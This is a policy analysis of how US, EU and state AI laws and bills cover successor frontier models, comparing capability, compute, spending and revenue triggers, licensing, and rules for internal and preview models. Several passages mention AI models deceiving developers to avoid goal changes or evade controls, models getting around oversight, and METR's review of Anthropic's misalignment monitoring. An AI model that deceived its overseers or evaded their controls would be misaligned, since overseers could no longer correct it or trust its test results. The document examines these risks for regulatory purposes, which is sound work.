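The developer can decline to take part, and the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval. Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on May 21 but withdrew it because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

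This way of selecting models has advantages for covering successors. The NSA can change its tests without waiting for a legislature or a long rulemaking. A specialized security model could qualify even if it took little extra compute to make. Developers would find it hard to design a model to fall just below a classified threshold. But secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan, and the public can't check whether the NSA treats similar models alike. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology wouldn't qualify.

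The order has no rule for updated versions. A developer that submits one model can decide not to submit the next one, even if it is more capable. Timing could also be a problem, because at Anthropic's pace, a 30-day review of one model could still be under way when the next was ready.

The clearest documented case of a developer holding back a model is Mythos, which Anthropic considered too great a cybersecurity threat to release to the public. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article (binarybreakaway, 2026), traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. The case shows that test results can affect a release without a legal requirement. But neither Anthropic's decision nor the later order would oblige another developer to hold back a model with the same abilities.

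### "Precursor" traits in the superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter capability trigger in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

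The bill also lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, they include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

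Renaming or distilling a model wouldn't get around this list, because the list is based on what a system can do. It's less clear whether the bill would leave any advanced model legal. Reason points out that when the sponsors announced the bill, they described existing models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is accurate, the bill would ban models that companies already sell. Casar has stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

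The wording on research illustrates the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. A court would have to decide whether that counted as "greatly" accelerating research and, if several models had contributed, which one was responsible.

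A trigger like this needs to specify a level of capability as well as the capability itself. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone occasionally, but few could maintain a complex deception for months. Congress could instead ban systems that reach a stated success rate on specified tests, and let the new department update the tests. The sponsors' summary does give the department a role in monitoring models and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. Supervised removal could let a developer keep a modified version of an otherwise illegal model.

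The bill is unlikely to pass soon because Republicans control Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar has since proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it might attract Republican support. But the current bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it, so a narrower version would need a clearer trigger.

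### What a capability test can miss

Developers can generally measure a model's abilities only after training it, so a company could finish a prohibited system before a test showed that it was prohibited. Testing partway through training helps, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish at that stage and may not be settled yet.

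The result also depends on how much help the model gets during the test. Suppose a rule covers any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of completing each task on one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the tester counts any success, the model would complete about 47% of the tasks with six attempts at each and 52% with seven (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52). The rule would therefore cover the same weights only if the tester allowed at least seven attempts. Better tools or more time to think could have a similar effect.

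Chance can also affect the score. A model that completes 55% of such tasks on average would still score below 50% on about one in seven 100-task tests. A developer that could repeat the test and report only the lowest score would have a good chance of avoiding the rule. The law would therefore need to specify the tools, the number of attempts and how to combine repeated tests. Those details would need updating as people found better ways to use models.

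Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another gap, which arises when two models are more dangerous together than either is alone. One might be a very capable autonomous agent that lacks sensitive biological knowledge, while a weaker model has the knowledge but can't act on it. Testing each model separately might find neither dangerous. A developer could create the risk by connecting them, without training a successor to either one.

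Some dangerous properties are also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments suggesting that advanced models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagree about whether this predicts behavior outside the laboratory. A model that deceived its testers could also make other test results unreliable.

### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers "perverse incentives" not to investigate or disclose them. A company that finds its model can help make a biological weapon takes on new duties, which it may be able to avoid by never running the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about advanced models.

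Other laws might not fix this. California's SB 53 forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks, but a developer that has never tested for a particular ability has no result to misrepresent.

Developers do sometimes report inconvenient results. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, although the rating led a watchdog to accuse the company of breaking its own rules. Anthropic publicized the dangers of Mythos. But these findings had only minor legal consequences. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, developers would be much more tempted not to look for precursor traits, because finding one could make a model illegal to possess, and some violations of the bill could lead to 20 years in prison.

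The bill's criminal penalties would partly offset this because they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Prosecutors could argue that a company was reckless if it deliberately avoided an obvious test. They would still have to prove that the model had the trait and that the company had ignored a serious risk of it.

The EU's compute presumption works better for large models because their providers gain nothing by skipping tests. Above 10^25 FLOP, the stricter rules already apply, and a provider that hasn't tested its model lacks the evidence to get out of them. Below the threshold, providers have a reason not to test, because a strong result could be evidence for designating the model as subject to those rules.

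### Mandatory testing and outside evaluators

A government can also require testing regardless of what the tests find. The US Senate bill S. 2938 would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part. LegisTrack, a site that summarizes legislation, reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face heavy penalties for refusing. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a similar site. A developer therefore couldn't avoid testing by claiming not to know what its model could do.

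This answers much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection. However, a distilled model could still use fewer than 10^26 operations and go untested, unless Congress explicitly covered distilled models, as New York's original RAISE Act did.

Another problem is that a developer may run the required tests but design them poorly or interpret the results generously. Outside evaluators can help with this if they have good access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, which led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

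METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Even an independent review can therefore leave a lot of uncertainty. This review concerned how models might behave, which is often harder to test than whether they can complete a task, so it doesn't show that all capability tests are equally weak.

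METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training. A more capable successor would weaken that reason even if Anthropic kept every safeguard unchanged. A regulator should therefore treat such a finding as valid only up to the level of ability tested, and require a new assessment when a successor exceeds it.

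## Regulating or licensing the developer instead of the model

A developer usually remains the same company when it replaces a model, so a law that regulates the company, as banking law regulates banks, can keep applying without anyone deciding whether the latest release counts as a new model. But "regulating the company" can mean three different things, and AI laws combine them in different ways.

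### Triggers, duties and licenses

A law can target the developer in three ways, each independent of the others. It can apply only to companies that meet some criterion, such as a level of revenue. It can impose duties about how a company runs its business, such as protecting research secrets or whistleblowers. It can also forbid a company to operate without a license. For example, a law could cover only companies with high revenue but require nothing except a safety test of each model. Another could cover anyone who has trained one very large model and regulate the company's security, staff and management.

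| Regime | Company-based trigger | Duties about the company's conduct | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking | Yes, and some rules depend on size | Yes | The company needs one |
| US drug approval | No | Some | Each drug needs approval |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, because revenue decides who faces the strictest rules | Some | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Partly, as in California | Some | None, but large developers must register |

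### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for a company-based trigger in July 2025. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Only spending on general models counts, meaning models intended to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and to reason at least about as well as a typical person. A legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine spending with other criteria.

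Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug. A drug takes years to develop, and nothing the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory will normally make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Similarly, they say, attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate an AI system, and its safety depends on constant monitoring by the developer.

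They also expect the companies at the frontier and their budgets to change much more slowly than their models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and may have been below California's threshold, while the company's total compute spending was growing about threefold a year. A law triggered by a company's spending would have covered OpenAI throughout.

A fixed dollar amount still goes out of date. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If a smaller company now spending $100 million a year on research matched that rate, its spending would pass $1 billion in about 20 months. A legislature would have to raise the figure from time to time to keep the law focused on the largest developers. That should be easier than revising a technical definition, because company budgets are simpler for legislators to follow than training methods.

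### Covering successors without defining them

The trigger determines only which companies the law covers. To cover those companies' later models, the law must also impose duties that don't depend on what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models and systems it is training, storing or using. It would also describe its tests and precautions. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm. Such decisions might include releasing a new model, updating an old one or connecting a model to new tools.

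Another of their examples is the model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. The law could require a company to keep an up-to-date spec covering every model it offers to the public, instead of requiring a new spec for each new model. The duty would then apply however the company divided its products into models.

These duties would cover the distilled student model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP described earlier, because the developer would have to report on all its models. They would also cover a system in which hundreds of small models work in parallel, none of them large enough to cross a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a company uses a large model to discover a more efficient design and then uses that design to train a small but powerful model. Their approach has the company report on both models, so no one would have to decide, as they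 would under a compute rule, whether the large model's computation counts toward the small one.

Some risks don't come from a particular model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own models, or an employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A company could also quietly abolish the internal committee that is supposed to prevent such failures. Imposing duties on the developer about security, hiring and management can address these risks before a successor model exists.

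Under this approach, it would still be difficult for a company to decide whether an update brings a "substantial capability gain", which is similar to deciding whether it has substantially modified a model. But a company that wrongly treated an update as minor would still have to cover it in its next regular report. Developers would also have less reason to avoid testing, because a bad result wouldn't bring them under the law.

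### California's mix of model and company triggers

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts training, a frontier model. The strictest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar mix of model and company regulation, in which training one large model would bring the whole company under the law, and call it a possible intermediate step.

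SB 53 doesn't go that far, because most of its duties concern the company's frontier models. Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. In 2027, it replaces that model with a better one trained with 8 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold. The company is still a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. The law firm Nelson Mullins agrees in its *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* that a developer keeps its duties for a frontier model even if its later compute use falls below the threshold.

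Like the distilled student, however, the replacement needs no transparency report or incident reports, and the company's safety framework doesn't have to cover it. If the company deleted the 2025 model, it would still be a large frontier developer but might have no model for the framework to cover.

Whistleblower protection is the exception, because in that part of the statute the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, whatever its training compute. The law therefore protects a safety employee who reports that the 2027 model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even though the company doesn't have to publish anything about that danger. A large developer must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

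The legislature could close most of the gap by applying a large developer's other duties to all its foundation models. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader in this way, but according to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

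### Spending compared with revenue

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group of companies with additional duties.

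Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters.

| Company | $1 billion research trigger | New York's original trigger | Current large-developer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue, $1.5 billion in AI research spending and one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue, $300 million in AI research spending and one model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
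| Efficient laboratory with $800 million in revenue, $400 million in AI research spending and no model above 6 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The startup is the most worrying omission from current law. Investors can pay for a very capable model long before the company sells anything. In California, the startup would have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. But it wouldn't need a safety framework, and SB 53's civil penalty wouldn't apply to it. The revenue test also lags by a year, so if the startup earned $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer only in 2028. A trigger that includes planned spending would cover the startup before it spent the money.

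The Out of Control blog post *More on SB 53* points out that the $500 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. A conglomerate can therefore face stricter rules than a specialized AI company that has trained a larger model. One practical reason to count all revenue is that a company could otherwise bundle its AI free with another product and report little AI revenue. But total revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of the risk from its models.

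None of the three triggers covers the efficient laboratory, although distillation and better training methods might make its models as capable as the startup's. Lowering the spending threshold to $300 million would cover it, but would also cover many companies far from the frontier.

### New York's registration rule

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires registration, which California's law doesn't. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's business names, offices, major owners and three contacts. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5%, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of at least 50%.

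The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners. A new model doesn't in itself require a new statement, because the required contents don't include a list of models. Registration therefore continues through any number of releases, but the state learns little about them from it. The office in charge can require more information in the statement and adopt further reporting rules. It could use these powers to ask for an up-to-date list of every model the company offers.

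The wording resembles a licensing requirement, since a company may not operate a frontier model without registering. But the statute sets no safety or competence standard for applicants, and it gives the office no express power to reject or suspend a company it considers unsafe. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. For other violations, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

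New York is still building the office. As of September, it had just hired its first full-time employee (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate AI unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

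### Licensing proposals since 2023

Licensing was a prominent idea before any of these laws existed. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered requiring a government license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. To get and keep a release license, a developer would have to show that it met safety standards. For a development license, it might have to protect its models from theft, keep a record of safety incidents and assess risks before each training run.

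They gave two reasons for starting before release. Someone could steal a model during development, and companies often use or test a model internally before offering it to the public. They compared this with the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and for dangerous biological agents, whose holders must register and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government could license either the activity or the company. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk work and might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They cited two surveys of Americans, in which 52% supported advance approval of certain AI systems in January 2022 and 70% did in April 2023.

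In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent licensing body. The body would have licensed companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have needed programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also have audited applicants. Since these programs belong to the company, they would have continued when the company replaced a model such as GPT-4.

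The two senators later sponsored S. 2938, the bill for mandatory federal testing, and most other recent proposals have also moved away from company licenses. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would base its requirements for audits, incident reports and risk management on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

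Some newer proposals would let governments order a company to shut down a model, one of the main powers of a licensing body, without creating licenses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security this power in certain emergencies. Governor Hochul has said that New York could also require a kill switch.

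### What a license adds to disclosure

Disclosure laws mostly let officials and the public learn about a problem, and the government can then penalize a company for breaking the rules. A license gives the regulator three more powers.

The regulator can suspend a license. Suppose it learns that a company skipped its biological-risk tests on the latest model. In California, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty, but SB 53 doesn't provide for blocking the next release. A licensing body could forbid new releases until the company completed the tests, and leave older models available so customers wouldn't lose a service they depend on.

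A regulator could also license a company with weak security on the condition that it not train a more capable model until it passes an inspection. The condition would cover the successor before training began, whatever its name or training compute.

Finally, licenses expire, so the company would have to show at each renewal that it still met the standards. Under a disclosure law, the government usually has to prove a violation. A regulator could also update the standards at each renewal.

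These advantages are greatest when the license belongs to the company. If each model needed its own license and a review took 90 days, a developer releasing a model every 25 days would usually have three or four applications under review at once. Regulators and developers would also have to argue over whether each small update counts as a new model. A company license avoids both problems, but suspending it is so severe that a regulator might hesitate to do it over one bad release. License conditions limited to a particular kind of model or risk would probably be more useful.

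### The FDA's attempt to approve software makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested company-level approval for medical software in its Pre-Cert pilot between 2017 and 2022. Like AI regulators, the agency had to oversee software that developers update often, but the law on medical devices dated from 1976. It explored whether it could assess a company's overall quality, then review that company's products more quickly. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to replace occasional oversight with continuous oversight.

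The nine companies that took part were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily, according to RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health*, which also describes two-day visits by FDA staff. The agency examined how the companies managed risk, tested software and responded to complaints. It identified 250 possible measures of performance, including defects, security problems and how often a company had to withdraw an update.

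The FDA then compared its new approach with ordinary reviews. In some tests, staff assembled mock applications that combined a company appraisal with a shorter product review, and considered whether these contained enough information to judge a device. The real applications still went through the normal process, so the tests did not speed up any company's approval.

The agency explained why it ended the pilot in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Much of the trouble was legal:

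- Federal paperwork rules require special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more organizations, and the FDA had limited the pilot to nine.
- It could formally apply the new approach only through one type of device application, so few products were available to test.
- Any special requirements it created for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.
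- It couldn't require participants to provide information beyond what existing law already demanded.

The first appraisals also lacked fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions. Short summaries of an appraisal tended to leave reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who hadn't seen the process. A plain statement that the company had passed, or a full report, worked better. California and New York could have the same problem, because they only require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

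Most importantly, the FDA found that a company appraisal couldn't replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device. Product-specific reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk devices. The FDA hadn't yet found a way to identify even the low-risk devices that would need only an appraisal. It still thought appraisals could shorten product reviews, but concluded that this would require new legislation.

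In *Digital Health Precertification*, Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues that precertification deserves another attempt with more support from Congress. The agency never had the powers to test company-level regulation properly, so the pilot doesn't show that the approach fails. The pilot does suggest that an AI regulator should keep testing individual models for dangerous abilities, even when it trusts the developer.

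### Restructuring, sales and contractors

A company could try to escape a company-based rule by changing its structure. Suppose a developer divides $1.2 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries. Each subsidiary would spend $400 million, which is below Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, and their sample wording doesn't mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators look for common control, for example, and labor law has a test for businesses that operate as a single enterprise. They also think evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

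SB 53 partly addresses this problem by adding together the revenue of all companies under common control, so moving sales to a subsidiary doesn't reduce the total. But it doesn't add together their training, so if one subsidiary trains a frontier model and another sells it, the selling company may not be a frontier developer. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group "acting in concert", which gives the state a better argument for treating the two companies as one developer.

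A spin-off is harder to deal with because the new company has different owners. If a large developer moved its researchers into an independent company, that company would start with no training history or previous revenue. It would become a frontier developer as soon as it started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it wouldn't count as large until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A spending trigger would cover it sooner if it planned to spend more than $1 billion. Lawmakers could also make duties transfer with the research team or the technology when a covered company splits.

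Sales and contracts raise a similar question about who trained the model. A company that buys a frontier model's weights hasn't trained it, and SB 53 has no rule making the buyer responsible. New York requires an updated disclosure statement after a sale, so the state might at least learn of the sale. The penalty for operating without a statement applies to "any person", which might include the buyer, but the duty to file applies only to large frontier developers.

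If a company hires a contractor to train a model, each could argue that the other is the developer. The EU avoids this by treating a company as the provider if it has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the money paid to the contractor should count as the hiring company's research spending.

So far, these methods of evasion are hypothetical. Reorganizing a company to avoid filing a few reports would cost more than filing them, and investors might object. A license that could delay a major release would give companies a much stronger reason to attempt evasion.

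### Open weights, foreign developers and smaller companies

Open-weight models weaken the connection between the developer and later versions. Anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model without the original company knowing, and may use too little computation to count as a developer under the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's signing memo said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of its knowledge. That is fair to the original developer, but it leaves no one clearly responsible for testing the modified model. Suspending the original developer's license wouldn't recall the downloaded copies either.

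New York's law applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, even if the company is based abroad. But the law could be hard to enforce against a foreign company, which may have no offices or assets in New York, and officials may be unable to check its research spending. If an American company hosts the foreign model for customers, a rule limited to developers would miss the business that New York could most easily reach. Lawmakers could give such hosts a narrow duty, such as checking that the developer has registered.

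Leaving out small companies could become a more serious problem if dangerous abilities spread beyond the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a rule for the largest developers would then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer. A separate rule might work if only a few smaller companies had models that could help with biological weapons. If many people had them, controls strict enough to work could threaten personal liberty. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the biggest developers would still need special rules because their systems would create new risks first.

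### Objections to regulating the company

Licensing could protect today's leading companies from competition. An established developer can pay for lawyers and inspectors and wait out months of delay more easily than a newcomer, and it may help write the standards. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, warned in a 2023 paper that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggested using independent experts, giving smaller organizations financial help, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

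Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high spending threshold exempts startups and so reduces the pressure toward concentration. This argument is convincing for disclosure requirements, which cost little compared with a billion-dollar research budget. It is less convincing for licensing, because a startup that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually exceed the threshold. A regulator that took a year to decide on its first application could protect incumbents even if the threshold were very high. Automatically granting a temporary license while the regulator considers the application would reduce this effect, but it would also let a company train a frontier model before the regulator had examined it.

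The other objection is that regulators can end up examining the company instead of its models. A developer may have good security, well-trained staff and a clear chain of responsibility, yet still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody noticed. The FDA's experience supports this concern. The original RAISE Act addressed the problem by also prohibiting the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that the governor and legislators had apparently agreed to remove the prohibition, and the amended text doesn't include it.

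Ball and Ramakrishnan would let a company-based law include duties about testing and releasing individual models, as long as the law's coverage didn't depend on each model's properties. A legislature could, for instance, use research spending to decide which companies to regulate, then require each one to run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on every version it releases, including distilled models and updates it considers minor. Worrying results would lead to a fuller assessment.

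## When duties begin: internal models, previews and unannounced updates

A duty to test every released version doesn't cover unreleased ones. Many duties in the EU and US laws begin when a developer makes a model available to others, so it can postpone them by using the model only inside the company or by calling early access a test. It can also change a released model without telling anyone, so outsiders may not know that a duty has begun.

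### Models that stay inside the company

Companies normally use a new model internally before they sell it. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal commentary last revised in May 2026, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model. Pistillo also cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, two months covers two or three releases.

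The gap between internal and public models may be growing. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

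Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but other risks remain. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that for internal research, companies often use versions without the usual safeguards. Companies may also let these models change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, with no customers or outside researchers to notice a problem. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

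If companies stop releasing their best models, a law whose duties start at release will cover only the weaker ones.

### "Placing on the market" in the EU

A provider's duties for a general-purpose model generally begin when it places the model on the EU market. The AI Act defines this as first supplying the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering the model as a download, through an online service or inside a chatbot counts.

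Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to decide which job applicants in the EU to reject would probably meet the second condition.

A model that writes a company's software is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. If an unreleased model wrote much of the software that runs Claude, the Commission could call it essential to the service. Anthropic could answer that its engineers would manage with an older model. CERRE adds that a back-office model may gradually come to support a service for customers without the company supplying the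 model to anyone.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. According to CERRE, this exemption doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. But it remains unclear whether a company that uses such a model only internally has placed it on the market.

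Pistillo's most persuasive argument that a model used only inside a company has been placed on the market relies on the rules for AI systems. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs tools and permissions, and connecting it to them creates an AI system. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and Recital 97 treats the provider's model inside such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper reason the same way. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that helps build its successor. Pistillo considers the question open.

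A company could also restrict a model to staff outside the EU. The Act might still apply if the company shared the model's output with its European staff, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

Whether a provider has duties for an unreleased successor depends largely on which pre-training run the model came from. If the provider has released one version, the Commission treats an internal version from the same run as the same model, and the duty to assess risks continues. The code of practice also requires signatories to describe the versions they use as well as those they sell. A newly pre-trained model has no released version to bring it under these duties. Kwon and Casper find that for internal-only systems, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, not the detailed Model Report. The Office may therefore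 know least about a company's newest models.

### Internal use under SB 53

Under California's SB 53, a purely internal model never needs a transparency report, but large developers must still cover such models in their safety frameworks. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, they must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also describe how they review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally" and how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

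Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies (Morrison Foerster, 2025). They are exempt from California's public records law.

These duties cover models the public may never see, which makes them more useful than a report at release. But at Anthropic's pace, a company could finish three or four models between summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". They describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company considered each change minor. The state receives a summary without the underlying test data and cannot independently check it. New York's rules are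 nearly identical.

Developers must report critical safety incidents involving internal models too, but the definition is narrow. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an internal model broke into another company's computers without causing such harm or deceiving its developer in this way, the developer might not have to report it.

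S. 2938, the federal bill for mandatory testing, would forbid developers to release a model without complying, but wouldn't stop them from using it internally. Officials could request the model's code and weights but, as Kwon and Casper note, they would first have to know which company to ask.

### Previews and the testing exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A provider could argue that testing a general-purpose model in these conditions is still exempt, because the definition concerns systems and such a model has no single intended purpose.

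The law sets out a procedure for testing high-risk systems in the real world. The provider writes a test plan, registers the test and obtains participants' informed consent, and the authorities supervise. CERRE finds no such procedure for general-purpose models. Testing such a model is either exempt or may trigger all the provider's duties.

CERRE describes three common practices near this boundary. The table gives the most likely result for each under the EU and California rules, though no court has confirmed these results.

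| Practice | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| A new model on a public comparison site | Probably on the market | Probably not deployed |
| A trial on a share of a product's users | On the market if the model comes from a new pre-training run; otherwise a version of a model already there | Unclear |
| A private preview for selected customers | Probably on the market | Not deployed while customers mainly evaluate it |

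On comparison sites such as LMArena, the public rates answers from different models, often before the models' commercial release. The developer is collecting evaluations, which favors the AI Act's exemption. But people can also use the models for real tasks free of charge, and the Act covers free supply. SB 53 is more lenient because it excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating a model.

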